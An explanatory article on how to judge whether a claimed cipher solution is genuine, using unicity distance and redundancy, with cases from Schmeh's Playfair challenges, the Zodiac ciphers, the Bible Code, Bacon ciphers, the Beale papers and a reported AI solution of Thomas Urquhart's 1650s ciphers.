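The 24-letter message was missing from the books list because a programming error had split "below" into "be low". But the other ranks show that the word models alone could not reliably identify the correct message. For the 22-letter message, both models ranked an incorrect sentence first, "would everyone care for it", and in the books model it led by a large margin. Both also ranked "wait for further instructions" first for the 26-letter message, and that sentence was correct.

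Schmeh's hints therefore provided evidence that was missing from the ciphertexts. For the 24-letter message, his reply reduced the list from a million sentences to 2,000, and the remark about spies gave the solvers a reason to prefer a sentence about a dead drop to one about a bold pilot. They were lucky that the right sentence was on the list at all. In more than a year of searching, their program produced it only once, with a score of 503, just above the cut-off of 500, whereas it produced the 22-letter answer 34 times. Since the search could so easily have missed the right answer, it probably missed many false fits too.

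### Why 24 letters were not enough

The 22-letter message was shorter than Deavours's unicity distance, so its ambiguity is expected. The 24-letter message was slightly longer, but Bean and Helm concluded that identifying the intended solution "was not possible" in practical terms.

They blame the missing articles. With "the" added in the usual places, as in "Find the dead drops below the bridge", both messages would have scored well. But the 24-letter message would then have had 30 letters and the 22-letter one 28, and Ekhall had already solved messages of those lengths, so both would have been too long for the challenge. An article gives the reader almost no new information, but its predictable letters help to expose wrong keys, which are unlikely to produce "the" in the right places. Leaving out the articles therefore removed some of the most useful evidence. It also made the right answer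 score badly as ordinary English, while false solutions such as "they say the liquor had gone" contained articles and scored well.

Bean and Helm also tried a model trained on harmful and toxic language, which ranked the sentences quite differently and favoured obscene ones. They suggest that a model trained only on military or spy messages might have done well. It seems plausible that such a model would rank the right sentence higher. But if it only stopped penalising missing articles, more wrong sentences would score well too, so it would also have to favour the right subjects to make the answer stand out.

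Another reason for caution is that the expected number of false fits is sensitive to the estimated redundancy of English. Deavours's unicity distance of 22.69 letters corresponds to a redundancy of 75%, or about 3.5 bits a letter in a 25-letter alphabet, so a 24-letter message should have only 0.04 false fits on average. Hellman's figure for the entropy of English implies a redundancy about a tenth lower, roughly 3.1 bits a letter, which raises the unicity distance to 25 letters and the expected number of false fits at 24 letters to about 12. At 26 letters, the expected number is below one on either estimate. The readers' lists contain more than a dozen passable phrases for the 24-letter message, so even the lower redundancy may be too high for texts this short, at least if a reader accepts slightly odd English.

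Cryptologists can allow for this uncertainty by requiring more text. Shapiro describes a formula by James Reeds that adds 20 divided by the redundancy in bits, which raises Deavours's figure for Playfair to about 28 letters. The 24-letter message is shorter than this, but so is "Wait for further instructions", which was a correct solution. Shapiro therefore treats a solution that fails such a standard as uncertain, but not necessarily false.

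### What the solvers were told

The solvers of these challenges had information that people working on historical ciphers usually lack. Schmeh told them that the cipher was Playfair and the language English, and they knew that his software had encrypted the messages correctly. With a cipher found in an archive, the type is often unknown, and the writer may have misspelled words or made encryption mistakes. The tests therefore show how much text is enough under good conditions, and a historical cipher of the same length may well be more ambiguous.

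Some of these conditions are easier to relax than others. A version of *ALICE* trained on several languages did better than earlier programs on a real historical cipher without being given the language, though it was still given the type of cipher.

The solvers could also get corrections from the person who set the problem. The first 24-letter ciphertext that Schmeh posted mistakenly contained a J, which the standard Playfair grid doesn't have, so he replaced it. For the next few years he told readers when their solutions were wrong. Without those replies, "they say the liquor had gone" could have passed for a solution, because it is good English and a valid key produces it.

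## Accepted and rejected decipherments in the historical record

Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* ranks historical ciphers by how easily other people can confirm a claimed solution. Solutions are easiest to confirm for ciphers that replace letters by a regular system, followed by ciphers with several symbols for the same letter, rearranged texts, book ciphers and finally artificial languages. The order roughly follows how much freedom the solver has, from least to most.

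A decipherment is easiest to verify when anyone can try the solver's key on another part of the text. Old spelling gives the codebreaker a little freedom, because scribes made mistakes and may have treated u and v, or i and j, as one letter, but a few such choices hardly matter in a long text.

The decipherment of even a very short message can be convincing if there are few possible keys. In about 1597, a reader of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin. Moving each letter 12 places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, or Lord Leicester, a statesman close to Elizabeth I. Shapiro compares the 24 possible shifts with the 110 billion possible strings of eight letters. If 10,000 of those strings make sense, the chance of an accidental reading is one in 458,000. He bases the 10,000 on the number of eight-letter English words, but this reading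 is an abbreviated title and a loosely spelled name, so a lenient reader might accept many more strings. Even with a million acceptable strings, the chance would be only about one in 4,600.

### The Zodiac killer's 340-symbol cipher

In 1969 a serial killer who called himself the Zodiac sent two long ciphers to newspapers in the San Francisco area. Both use homophonic substitution, in which several symbols can stand for the same letter, so that common letters don't stand out. A couple, Donald and Bettye Harden, saw the first cipher in the newspapers and solved it within about a week. The second, called Z340 for its 340 symbols, remained unsolved for 51 years.

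*The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke, 2024) describes how the three solved the cipher and why earlier claims failed. In 1986 Robert Graysmith published a reading that he reached partly by rearranging letters. The FBI objected that "any random selection of words could be arranged" to be as logical. Free rearrangement is an extreme form of tolerance. In a long English text, it gives the solver about 4 bits of choice per letter, which is more than English's redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, so extra text doesn't help to rule out wrong readings.

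In 2017 the mathematician Craig Bauer presented a reading of the cipher's first eight lines and two later ones on a television series. It begins "Here it is I kill both night and day" and ends with the name "Richerd M Nikson". Other codebreakers on the programme objected, but the producers cut their objections. Láng complains that the reading covers too little text for a cipher with so many symbols. The first eight lines have only 136 symbols, and the whole cipher uses 63 different ones, so many appear too rarely for anyone to test the letters assigned to them. Bauer's reading also left half of the 20 lines unexplained.

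The successful solution began with evidence that the killer had rearranged his message. In 2015 Van Eycke and a member of an online forum independently noticed that pairs of symbols 19 places apart repeated unusually often. There were 37 repeats, compared with an average of 20 when the symbols were shuffled. Blake generated many possible rearrangements, and in December 2020 he and Oranchak began running 655,088 of them through AZdecrypt, a program Van Eycke had written to solve homophonic ciphers.

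One result contained "hope you are", "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber" among gibberish. Readable phrases covered only 23% of the text, and scattered phrases were not unusual in wrong solutions. But these sounded like the killer's letters, so Oranchak tried the first nine rows separately. He fixed the three phrases in place, which gave values to 27 of the 63 symbols, and let the program find the rest. The new text included "that wasnt me on the tv show". Seventeen days before the killer posted the cipher, a man claiming to be the Zodiac had phoned a live television programme and said he didn't want to go to the gas chamber.

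Fixing phrases in advance could have forced a false reading, but the team later found that the program could solve the same nine rows without fixed phrases if it scored sequences of at least seven letters. The number of rearrangements is also less of a concern than it may seem, because choosing among 655,088 of them adds 19.3 bits to the key, equivalent to the redundancy of about six letters. Blake had generated billions in earlier experiments, but even ten billion would add only 33 bits, equivalent to the redundancy of about ten letters.

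The other 11 rows provided a further test. Every symbol in the cipher appears in the first nine rows, so the team already had a value for each one. When they applied those values and the same rearrangement to the next nine rows, they got garbled text with some recognisable English, such as "nothing when they reach". Van Eycke found that the killer had misplaced a symbol in one row and had left the phrase "life is" out of the rearrangement. In the last two rows, most of the words were written backwards. With these repairs and a few changes to the key, the whole cipher became readable, apart from some misspellings.

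The team made the repairs after seeing the garbled text, so they count as tolerance. The 11 rows contain 187 letters, with about 600 bits of redundancy. Choosing which symbol to move and which phrase to leave out takes about 26 bits, and choosing how to divide and reverse the words in the last two rows takes at most 53. Allowing six wrong letters adds 64 bits, and changing as many as ten symbols in the key adds 83. These choices total about 226 bits, far too few for a wrong key to produce 187 letters of readable text.

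The killer's mistakes also hid the right answer for a time by causing a partial test to reject a nearly correct rearrangement. Van Eycke proposed it in May 2020, but AZdecrypt found no readable text in it.

### How much text Z340 needed

In *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, von zur Gathen calculated whether 340 symbols were enough to rule out other solutions. He described a general system that could have produced the cipher and added up the choices it allowed, measured in bits.

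| Choice | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A letter for each of the 63 symbols | 26^63 | 296.1 |
| How to divide the grid into sections | 26,167 | 14.7 |
| How to rearrange each section | 208 | 7.7 |
| Up to 25 irregular letters | (340 choose 25) × 27^25 | 244.1 |
| Total | | 562.6 |

He found 21 irregularities, including spelling mistakes, the use of V for K and the letters of "life is", and generously allowed 25. This tolerance accounts for more than two-fifths of the total.

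He divided the total, 562.6 bits, by the redundancy of each symbol to get a unicity distance. With 63 equally common symbols, each can carry log₂ 63, or 5.98 bits. He estimated the entropy of the killer's prose at 1.8 bits a character, or 2.28 bits a symbol after allowing for the missing spaces. The redundancy is the difference, 3.70 bits, which gives a distance of 152 symbols. Counting only the 296 bits for the substitution gives 80. He therefore put the distance between 80 and 152 symbols, although other estimates of the entropy moved the upper figure to between 132 and 183.

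The division probably overstates the redundancy. A wrong key turns the 63 symbols into only 26 letters, so each position can provide at most 4.70 bits for testing a reading. The other 1.28 bits come from having several symbols for the same letter and don't help to test the message. With 4.70 in place of 5.98, the distance becomes about 232 letters, or 314 with the highest estimate of the entropy. Z340 is still longer than that, but by a smaller margin. On the other hand, von zur Gathen's count of the keys is too high, because, as Shapiro points out, such counts include very unlikely keys, such as those giving most of the extra symbols to a rare letter like Z.

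Von zur Gathen also described the system after he knew the solution, which is a form of tolerance. But if the distance is 232 letters, the remaining 108 letters provide another 260 bits of redundancy. A false fit would become likely only if solvers could choose among about 2^260 equally complicated systems. He knows of no rival solution for which anyone has described a system.

The Zodiac killer's shorter ciphers don't contain enough text to single out one solution. One has only 13 symbols, and people have proposed thousands of readings of it. Another has 32 symbols, 29 of them different, so a solver can easily find a key that turns it into almost any message of that length.

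### Hidden messages in ordinary texts

Others can easily confirm the solution to a transposition cipher if its rule for rearranging the letters accounts for every letter. Láng finds more false claims among searches that pick out a few letters and ignore the rest. For example, every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI, but only by coincidence.

The best-known search of this kind is the Bible Code. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported that the Torah contains the names of rabbis who lived long after its composition, spelled out in equally spaced letters. The journalist Michael Drosnin used the idea to look for modern events. "Obama" has four letters in Hebrew, and Drosnin's program looked for them at any equal spacing, such as every 1,200 letters. He would then print the text in rows of 1,200 letters, so the name ran down a column, and look for related words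 nearby.

In a text of 300,000 letters, about the length of the Torah, such a search for a four-letter name can try roughly 30 billion combinations of starting point, spacing and direction. If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, any four-letter name would appear about 128,000 times by chance. Each occurrence produces a different grid, with different words nearby.

Drosnin said that he would take his critics seriously if they could find assassinations in *Moby Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues did so. The search is harder in English because names usually have more letters, but a seven-letter name such as Trotsky should still appear about 20 times in a text of a million letters. They found Trotsky with "hammer" nearby, along with Abraham Lincoln, Indira Gandhi, John F. Kennedy and others. Princess Diana's name crossed those of Dodi al-Fayed and their driver. They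 also found a "prediction" of a terrorist attack in Bali in Drosnin's own chapter on the September 11 attacks. These results are strong evidence against Drosnin's method, because it worked just as well on books that nobody believes contain prophecies. They are less direct evidence against the claim about the rabbis, which relied on statistical analysis.

Comparison texts can also test claims about other hidden messages. R. H. Winnick argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Henry Wriothesley, in his *Sonnets*, because three lines each contain all the letters of WRIOTHESLEY twice. The book has over 2,100 lines, and Shapiro calculates that about three should do this by chance. Winnick found a similar rate in sonnets by other poets but kept his theory, arguing that the three lines had special poetic importance. Shapiro rejects this defence because people can almost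 always find something special about a result after seeing it.

### The Friedmans' criteria

Many people have claimed that Francis Bacon hid messages in Shakespeare's plays to show that he wrote them. The American cryptologists William and Elizebeth Friedman examined these claims in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). William had led the team that broke Japan's "purple" cipher before Pearl Harbor, as TIME noted when the book appeared.

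Shakespeare Authorship Page's *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* summarises the Friedmans' criteria for a valid cipher. The message must be grammatical and mean something, though it doesn't have to be true. The key may be complicated, but it must be unambiguous, and anyone who knows the rules must be able to apply them exactly.

A method proposed by a Dr Cunningham shows why the second requirement matters. The Friedmans applied it to a page from a school edition of *Julius Caesar*. According to a passage quoted on the website David Hurley in Japan, they obtained a message saying that "Theodore Roosevelt is the true author of this play" and that Bacon stole it from him. The message is grammatical and meaningful, so it meets the first requirement as well as a message naming Bacon as the author would. But a method that can produce either message doesn't have an unambiguous key, so neither message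 is evidence of who wrote the play.

Another claim involved the biliteral cipher, which Bacon did invent. It uses two typefaces, and the pattern of typefaces in each group of five printed letters stands for one letter of the message. In 1899 Elizabeth Wells Gallup announced that she had found such messages in Bacon's works. The cipher works well when people can easily tell its two signs apart. *How to Make Anything Signify Anything* (Sherman, 2010) describes a 1918 photograph in which the Friedmans' students spelled "Knowledge is power" by facing forwards or sideways. One soldier looked the wrong way, and there weren't enough people to finish the last letter, but most of the motto is intact.

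If the two typefaces are hard to tell apart, the decipherer can choose the one that gives a better message. The Friedmans described this kind of decipherment as "a kind of collaboration between the decipherer and the text". A decipherer who can choose the typeface of two of every five printed letters has 2 bits of tolerance for each letter of the message. Choosing the typeface of four gives 4 bits, which is more than the redundancy of English.

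The same criteria can support a claim that a text contains a hidden message. Each chapter of *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book printed in 1499, begins with a decorated capital. In order, the capitals spell a 38-letter Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". The sentence is grammatical, and the rule for reading it leaves the reader no choices. Readers would have accepted any sensible sentence, so the Shakespeare Authorship Page overstates the evidence by calculating the odds against these exact letters. If Latin is about as redundant as English, the chance of getting some sensible sentence is about one in 4 × 10^36, which is still far too small for coincidence to be a plausible explanation.

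Small changes to a rule for finding hidden text can make it useless. Shapiro describes a sixteenth-century French dialogue whose author was unknown until scholars noticed that the first letters of a 14-line poem spelled THOMAS SEBILLET. He estimates that there were only about ten obvious places to look for a name. If readers could take any of the first ten letters of each line, they would have 10^14 choices, or 46.5 bits. Fourteen letters of English have only about 45 bits of redundancy, so we would expect roughly three sensible readings by chance.

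### The Beale papers

In a book cipher, numbers give the positions of words or letters in a book that the sender and recipient have agreed on. The Beale papers, published in the 1880s, contain three such lists of numbers, supposedly left by a treasure hunter in the 1820s. James Ward was said to have solved the second using the US Declaration of Independence. Each number stood for the first letter of the word at that position in the Declaration. The message describes a hoard of gold and says that the first list gives its location and the third names the heirs, but nobody has found the key to either list.

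If someone found the right book, the solution would be easy to confirm, because choosing one from 100 million books would add only 27 bits to the key, equivalent to about eight letters of text. Book ciphers are harder to judge when the solver also allows for counting errors or different editions.

When cryptologists repeated the decryption of Beale's second list, they got a text far from Ward's clear message. Copies of the Declaration differ slightly, for instance in whether they print some words as one or two, and Beale had misnumbered words. To get his message, Ward needed the same version as Beale and the same counting errors, yet the published account mentions no difficulties. Two people are very unlikely to have made the same errors independently. Láng suggests that Ward may have had no difficulties because he wrote the cipher himself. Ward may instead have adjusted the numbering until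 the text made sense, without saying so.

There are other reasons to suspect a hoax. The third list is supposed to contain the names and addresses of thirty men and their relatives, but its 618 characters allow only about ten letters for each of at least sixty names, and none for the addresses. Applying the Declaration to the first list produces no message, but at one point the letters run in alphabetical order from A to P. Some people think a bored hoaxer did this, while others think it hints that the real message has a second layer of encryption.

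Recent statistical studies mostly favour the view that the Beale ciphers are a hoax, but nobody can prove that a list of numbers has no solution. William Friedman joked that he believed in the ciphers on some days and thought them a hoax on others. Decrypting the second list didn't settle the matter, because the message it contains could be false.

### Word codes and unknown scripts

Láng considers the hardest case to be artificial languages, in which a group of signs can stand for a whole word or idea. If someone claims that a manuscript is an unordered list of nouns, any choice of nouns would fit, and another person could just as easily read it as a list of demons or alchemical terms. Such a text doesn't have to make sense, so even a long one has no redundancy to test the reading against.

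A decipherment can be tested by requiring it to produce sensible sentences. If a group of signs could mean any of 10,000 words, choosing its meaning adds about 13 bits to the key. An English word averages about 4.5 letters and carries about 7 bits of entropy, so each word of text provides about 6.5 bits of redundancy. On this rough estimate, each group would have to appear more than twice on average before a reading became convincing. If a group can have several meanings, the text has to be longer.

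The Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, is the main example of a word code that codebreakers claim to have solved. Earlier readers variously thought it was in Old Hungarian, Latin, Romanian or Sanskrit. The Hungarian researchers Gábor Tokai and Levente Király first used repeated passages to put loose pages in order. They then used the biblical pictures to identify the names of the four evangelists, worked out the numerals and gradually assigned meanings to other groups of symbols. They required each symbol to have one meaning and any exception to have its own evidence. Some exceptions are awkward, such as a group that can mean "we", "man" or "you".

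Láng nevertheless finds the solution convincing, because vocabulary from one part of the codex makes sense of other parts. Tokai and Király found the Lord's Prayer and a passage from Matthew about good and bad fruit. The numbers also match those in the Gospels, such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. This is stronger evidence than a generally religious text would be, because a solver led by the pictures to expect Bible stories could choose meanings to suit them, but would find it harder to make the same numerals fit one story after another. First reactions were mixed, and general lists of ciphers still include the codex among the unsolved ones.

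The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc found on Crete, is a much weaker case. It has about 240 signs, of 45 kinds, and at most one of the following three readings can be right. In 1911 George Hempl read it as a Greek text in which a prophetess dedicates spoils. Jean Faucounau read it as a Greek hymn to a man called Arion. In 2004 Winfried Achterberg and colleagues read it as a letter to Nestor in Luwian, an ancient language of what is now Turkey.

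The Phaistos Disc might be long enough to confirm a decipherment if we knew its language and how the script worked. If each sign stood for one of 60 syllables, the key would have about 266 bits. A two-letter syllable has about 3 bits of entropy if the language is as predictable as English, which leaves about 2.9 bits of redundancy per sign, so about 90 signs should be enough. But solvers also choose the language, the direction of reading and the spelling rules. If those rules let each sign be read in four ways, the redundancy falls to 0.9 bits per sign and the solver needs nearly 300 signs, more than the disc has. Faucounau's spelling rules are flexible in this way. He gives one sign the value "s" and uses it at the end of the word *kas*, but leaves the same sound unwritten at the end of *ahamos*.

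### Expert opinion and independent checks

Whether a solution counts as correct doesn't depend only on whether experts accept it. Experts have supported doubtful solutions: Bauer edited the journal *Cryptologia*, and a leading academic publisher printed Winnick's theory. The Francis Bacon Society's *Bacon's Ciphers Re-examined* claims that the Friedmans originally endorsed the ciphers they later rejected. The society has an interest in defending those ciphers, but a change of mind would weaken the case against them if that case depended on the Friedmans' authority. The Roosevelt message would still be evidence against Cunningham's method, whoever produced it.

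Independent checks give a better reason to accept a solution. Donald Marsh, a mathematician and former president of the American Cryptogram Association, verified the Hardens' solution to the first Zodiac cipher. Oranchak and colleagues sent their solution of Z340 to the FBI on 5 December 2020, and six days later the FBI announced that it had independently verified the decryption. Jeanne Anderson, one of its cryptanalysts, found a simple way to produce the same rearrangement on paper by moving triangular blocks of letters. Other people can now check the solution without relying on the solvers' judgement or the FBI's, by reversing the rearrangement with free software and applying the key themselves.

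Getting the same text from the same key proves that the solver followed a definite rule, but the text can still be wrong, as the false solutions to the 24-letter Playfair challenge showed. The message must also be long enough to make a false fit unlikely, as Z340 is.

The Rohonc Codex is harder to check in this way, because a reader must first learn its vocabulary and unusual grammar. Tokai and Király have put the manuscript and a searchable dictionary online, so readers can look up a group and compare its meaning across the codex. A stronger test would be to give several people the dictionary and a page whose translation they had not seen. If they independently produced nearly the same text, there would be much less reason to think its meaning depended on the translator.

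## Solutions to old ciphers reported by AI systems

On 31 August 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a cipher from 1653 in 44 minutes. Jaff, who ran the test, had asked the model to choose an unsolved cipher. He steered it away from ciphers that could have many plausible answers and from the hardest ones, which thousands of people had already worked on. The model looked at various ciphers and gave up on those where it made no progress. Over the previous few months, Jaff had given other leading models similar tasks, but none had produced a solution he could verify.

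The cipher, called the Cyphral Distich, consists of two rows of 32 numbers and was written by Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist. In *Logopandecteision or An Introduction to the Universal Language* (1653), Urquhart described a language he claimed to have invented, and attacked his creditors and the Church of Scotland. The Distich is at the end of at least some copies of the book.

*Notes and Queries* posed the Distich as an open problem in 1899. Klaus Schmeh, who set the Playfair challenges, suggested in ScienceBlogs' *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) that Urquhart might have used a nomenclator, a table that gives each letter, and some whole words and names, its own code. In ScienceBlogs' *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* (2019), he still described the poems as unsolved.

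### The rule for the Distich

The Distich follows 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations. He wrote that no other number would have suited them so well. A poem accompanying the cipher promises an honest reader "his own heart's wishes", and the petitions repeatedly end with words such as "wish", "desire" and "hope". Fable concluded that the petitions were the key.

The first number in a row is how many words to count into the first petition, and the first letter of the word reached is the first letter of the message. The second number applies to the second petition, and so on. The second row starts again from the first petition.

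| Number in the first row | Word to find | First letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5th word of the 1st petition | O |
| 3 | 3rd word of the 2nd petition | G |
| 27 | 27th word of the 3rd petition | O |
| 38 | 38th word of the 4th petition | D |
| 32 | 32nd word of the 5th petition | U |
| 14 | 14th word of the 6th petition | P |

The entire first row gives "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second gives "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

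Earlier solvers had tried frequency analysis and various kinds of substitution, which assume that a number means the same thing wherever it appears. Under Urquhart's rule, a number's meaning changes, so no fixed table of numbers and letters could have produced the message. The number 3 appears six times and stands for G, R, E, O, A and L. In the word "supreme", the letters U, P and M and the first E are all written as 20.

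### Whether chance could produce the Distich

Jaff calls the result "extremely self-verifying" but doesn't estimate how many wrong rules would also give a sensible message. A rough calculation supports him. Hellman's figure of 3.2 bits of redundancy a letter gives about 205 bits for 64 letters. That is too high here, because a wrong rule would still pick out the first letters of real words, and some first letters are much more common than others. Seventeenth-century spelling was also loose, as "Charls" shows. A more cautious 2.5 bits a letter gives 160 bits.

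The solver had much less freedom than this. Jaff notes that one number is off by one unless the Latin phrase "hinc inde" counts as a single word. If any one of the 64 numbers may be off by one in either direction, there are 128 options, or 7 bits. The choice of rule is harder to count, because Fable found the rule after studying the book. But even a free choice among a billion rules would add only 30 bits. Subtracting these 37 bits from 160 leaves 123, so the expected number of false fits is about 10^-37.

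The two rows end in "and" and "land", which rhyme, as the lines of a distich (a pair of lines of verse) often do. The political content is weaker evidence. A prayer for Charles II suits a royalist, but readers would have accepted a complaint about Urquhart's creditors just as readily.

Anyone can also check the solution without the book by looking at the sizes of the numbers. To encrypt a letter by this rule, the writer needs a word in the right petition that begins with that letter, and the easiest choice is the first such word. Many English words begin with T, so he should find one almost at once, but he may have to read a long way to find one that begins with K. In the decoded message, the three Ts come from the numbers 1, 1 and 5, the two Ks from 70 and 13, and the four Ls from 66, 56, 6 and 3.

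In the four places where both rows need the same letter from the same petition, the second row always has the larger number, as if Urquhart had moved on to a later word to avoid repeating himself. These samples are small, but there is no reason to expect either pattern in a false fit.

### The longer cipher in *The Jewel*

Urquhart had published another cipher a year earlier in *The Jewel*, a book that also contains an appeal for his release from prison in London. Its 285 numbers are arranged in eight rows, called the Cyphral Octastich, and a final row of ten, called the Decagram. After solving the Distich, Fable tried a similar rule on this cipher, using the pages of the book in place of the petitions. The first number gives a word on page 1, the second a word on page 2, and so on.

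The result is a prayer, in eight rhyming lines, for God to preserve the royal family and let Charles II "beare the supreme sweigh" over the English, Scots and Irish. "Sweigh" is a spelling of a Scots word for controlling power, and Fable found the same idiom in a Scots dictionary. The Decagram gives "Amen, so be it", which has ten letters.

Each row of numbers ends where a line of verse ends. Schmeh had posted the numbers in rows in 2017, so neither Fable nor Jaff arranged them to fit the verse. His version has 38 numbers in the third row, 39 in the fourth, 31 in the seventh and 34 in the eighth, matching the letter counts of those lines of the prayer. His sixth row has only 28 numbers, although the line has 33 letters. The rows add up to the total of 285 only if the sixth has 33, so the ScienceBlogs post probably omits five by mistake. Anyone who applied the right rule to that version would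 have got nonsense for the last two lines, because every number after the gap would lead to the wrong page.

The reading needs more exceptions than the Distich did. The rule uses a new page for each of 285 numbers, but *The Jewel* has only 284 numbered pages. From the 159th number onwards, each number works on the page before the expected one. Nine letters in the fifth line make no sense. By Fable's count, 231 of the 275 positions it could read work exactly, and the other 44 are one to three words off. It attributes these differences to features of the digital text that make words hard to count, including hyphens, ampersands, paragraph numbers and a Greek phrase that the transcribers left out.

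Those explanations may well be right. If they are only excuses, and the solver was free to adjust any 44 of the 275 numbers, there are about 2^170 ways to choose which 44 (170 bits). Each could then move one, two or three words in either direction, and these six options add another 114 bits, bringing the tolerance to about 284 bits. At 2.5 bits a letter, 275 letters have about 690 bits of redundancy, so roughly 400 remain. Choosing where to shift the pages and which letters to skip would use little more than 20 of them. The redundancy would have to fall to about 1 bit a letter before the 44 adjustments could explain the result.

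The small number of adjustments matters because the solver would have seven words to choose from at each position if it could move every number by up to three words in either direction. That choice amounts to 2.8 bits, more than the assumed redundancy of 2.5 bits.

In all 231 exact positions, the number also leads to the first word on the page that begins with the needed letter, though the rule doesn't require this. Someone with only the prayer and the book could therefore predict most of the numbers. In a false reading, a T could come from any of the dozens of words on a page that begin with T.

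Some of these matches would happen by luck, because many of the numbers are small, and a word near the top of a page is often the first on that page to start with its letter. But even if luck produced a match half the time, the chance of 231 or more matches in 275 would be less than one in 10^31.

### The nine unread letters

The nine letters that make no sense are CONERTHTO. They come after "and" at the start of the fifth line and before "this usurp'd authoritie reigne in his royal predecessors stead". Fable tried shifting the pages, dropping a letter and changing misprinted numbers, but none of these gave English. It concluded that either Urquhart or the printer had made a mistake.

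Fable also pointed out that eight of the nine numbers lead to the first word on the page that begins with that letter. This is weak evidence that the letters are right, because all but one of the numbers (2, 1, 4, 5, 56, 5, 5, 2 and 4) are small, and a word so close to the top of the page will usually be the first with its initial.

An anonymous commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog suggested that "Conerth" was a spelling of "Cornerth", supposedly an offshoot of the de Grey family. The line would then begin "And Conerth to this usurp'd authoritie", which is hard to make sense of. A solver who may treat any unexplained letters as a name could explain almost anything.

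Another possibility, which none of the commenters raised, is "contrar to", a Scots form of "contrary to". The prayer would then ask that Charles, contrary to this usurped authority, should reign in his predecessors' place. The phrase matches CONERTHTO in six of its nine letters. The three that differ, E, T and H, are the only ones of the nine that come from the number 5, which could point to a printing fault.

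Nine letters are too few to confirm a guess that changes three of them. Three letters can be changed in 1.3 million ways, or about 20 bits of tolerance. Nine letters have about 29 bits of redundancy at the usual rate, or 21 at the lower rate that Shannon used for short passages. The expected number of false fits is therefore between 0.003 and 0.8. The phrase must also suit the sentence around it, which lowers the number, but allowing Scots words and old spellings raises it.

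The book could provide better evidence. If "contrar to" is right, someone should be able to find the first T on page 152, the first A on page 154 and the first R on page 155, and see whether a printer could easily have misprinted their positions as 5.

This uncertainty hardly affects the rest of the prayer. The lines before and after the gap follow the rule whatever the nine letters are, and the calculation above doesn't include those letters.

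### The dispute over the original books

The announcement soon met an objection on The Colony, an online AI community, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka yüzyılların sırrını 44 dakikada çözdü* reported. According to an analysis there, the British Library's 1653 copy of *Logopandecteision* has ornaments, Latin phrases and a closing text after the 32nd petition, but no numbers. Jaff had taken the cipher from an 1834 edition.

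The objection also came up in comments on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026), a short post that called the solution typical of what AI does well, namely tasks with "lots of searching and testing". KC wondered whether more specialists in historical ciphers would give their views. Robinson (2026) argued that AI's big achievements so far had come from large problems whose answers people could check with simple rules.

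A commenter called kjfriedo replied that other copies differ. According to kjfriedo, the National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy that contains the Distich. Kjfriedo also reported obtaining scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow, in which the leaves with the Octastich are original to the volume. The comments don't include the scans, so other readers can't yet check them.

Using the scans, kjfriedo tested the most doubtful part of the Octastich and got the same nine letters, CONERTHTO. The next number gave T by the ordinary rule, and the three after that gave H, I and S with the page shift, spelling "this". The H depends on how one counts a word split between two lines. The page numbering is normal in this part of the book, so a missing or repeated page can't explain the shift. Kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 numbers.

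On 14 September, Grasso (2026) wrote in *Dopo 370 anni il Cyphral Distich non è più un mistero* that specialists in historical ciphers had not yet independently verified the solution. David Oranchak, one of the three people who solved the Zodiac killer's 340-symbol cipher, later did so. In a comment on 7 November, in the same thread as KC and Robinson, he wrote that he had made a video showing how to check both solutions, which "do appear to be correct". But he had traced the Distich back only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 edition of *The Jewel*, and he asked readers for help finding earlier copies.

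Oranchak distinguishes the meaning of the ciphers from their origin. If an editor invented the Distich in 1834, he would still have had to count words in the petitions to spell out a message, and that message would still be the one Fable found. The British Library copy is therefore a reason to doubt who wrote the Distich and when, but not to doubt the reading. However, Vals AI's description of the cipher as 370 years old does depend on finding the numbers in a copy from 1653.

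We can at least rule out that Fable made up the numbers, because the Distich was in print in 1834 and Schmeh posted the Octastich on his blog nine years before Fable solved it.

Copies of the same early book could differ without any forgery, because printers sometimes changed a page partway through a print run and the last leaves were easily lost. Fable noted that the copy of *The Jewel* behind the digital text lacks the final leaves, where the Octastich appears. The missing numbers in one library's copy are therefore weak evidence of a forgery. A clear photograph of the Distich in another 1653 copy would be much better evidence of its age than a blog comment.

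Oranchak and kjfriedo repeated Fable's steps but did not find the solution independently. Selman, in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, describes a case with more kinds of confirmation. In August 2025 she published a challenge to decipher a letter William Perwich sent from the court of Louis XIV in 1670. By late September she had two solutions, one from Matthew Brown and another from George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo.

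Both solutions made sense as a columnar transposition, in which the sender writes the message in rows and then takes the letters column by column in a secret order. The letter also contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day. If many readings had fitted, separate solvers would probably have chosen different ones, and the Venetian report would have been unlikely to match. For Urquhart's ciphers, verification depends more on the length of the text and the fixed rule, and the calculations above suggest that these are enough.

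### A name in 13 symbols

The Zodiac killer's 13-symbol cipher follows the words "My name is", so it is an obvious target for an AI system that can search through lists of names. But the cipher is far too short for anyone to confirm an answer.

The cipher has eight different symbols. One appears three times, three appear twice and the other four appear once. If each symbol always stands for the same letter, the killer's name must repeat letters in the same places. At the letter frequencies of ordinary English, about one 13-letter string in 700,000 would do this.

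Even a test that seems this strict leaves many possible names, because the population is so large. About 200 million people lived in the United States in 1970. If an eighth of them had 13-letter full names, nearly 40 of those 25 million people would have a name that fits. If we allow for one wrong letter, because the killer often made such mistakes in his longer ciphers, the number rises to about 3,000. Nicknames, middle initials and rearranged letters would add many more. The killer may also not have given his name at all.

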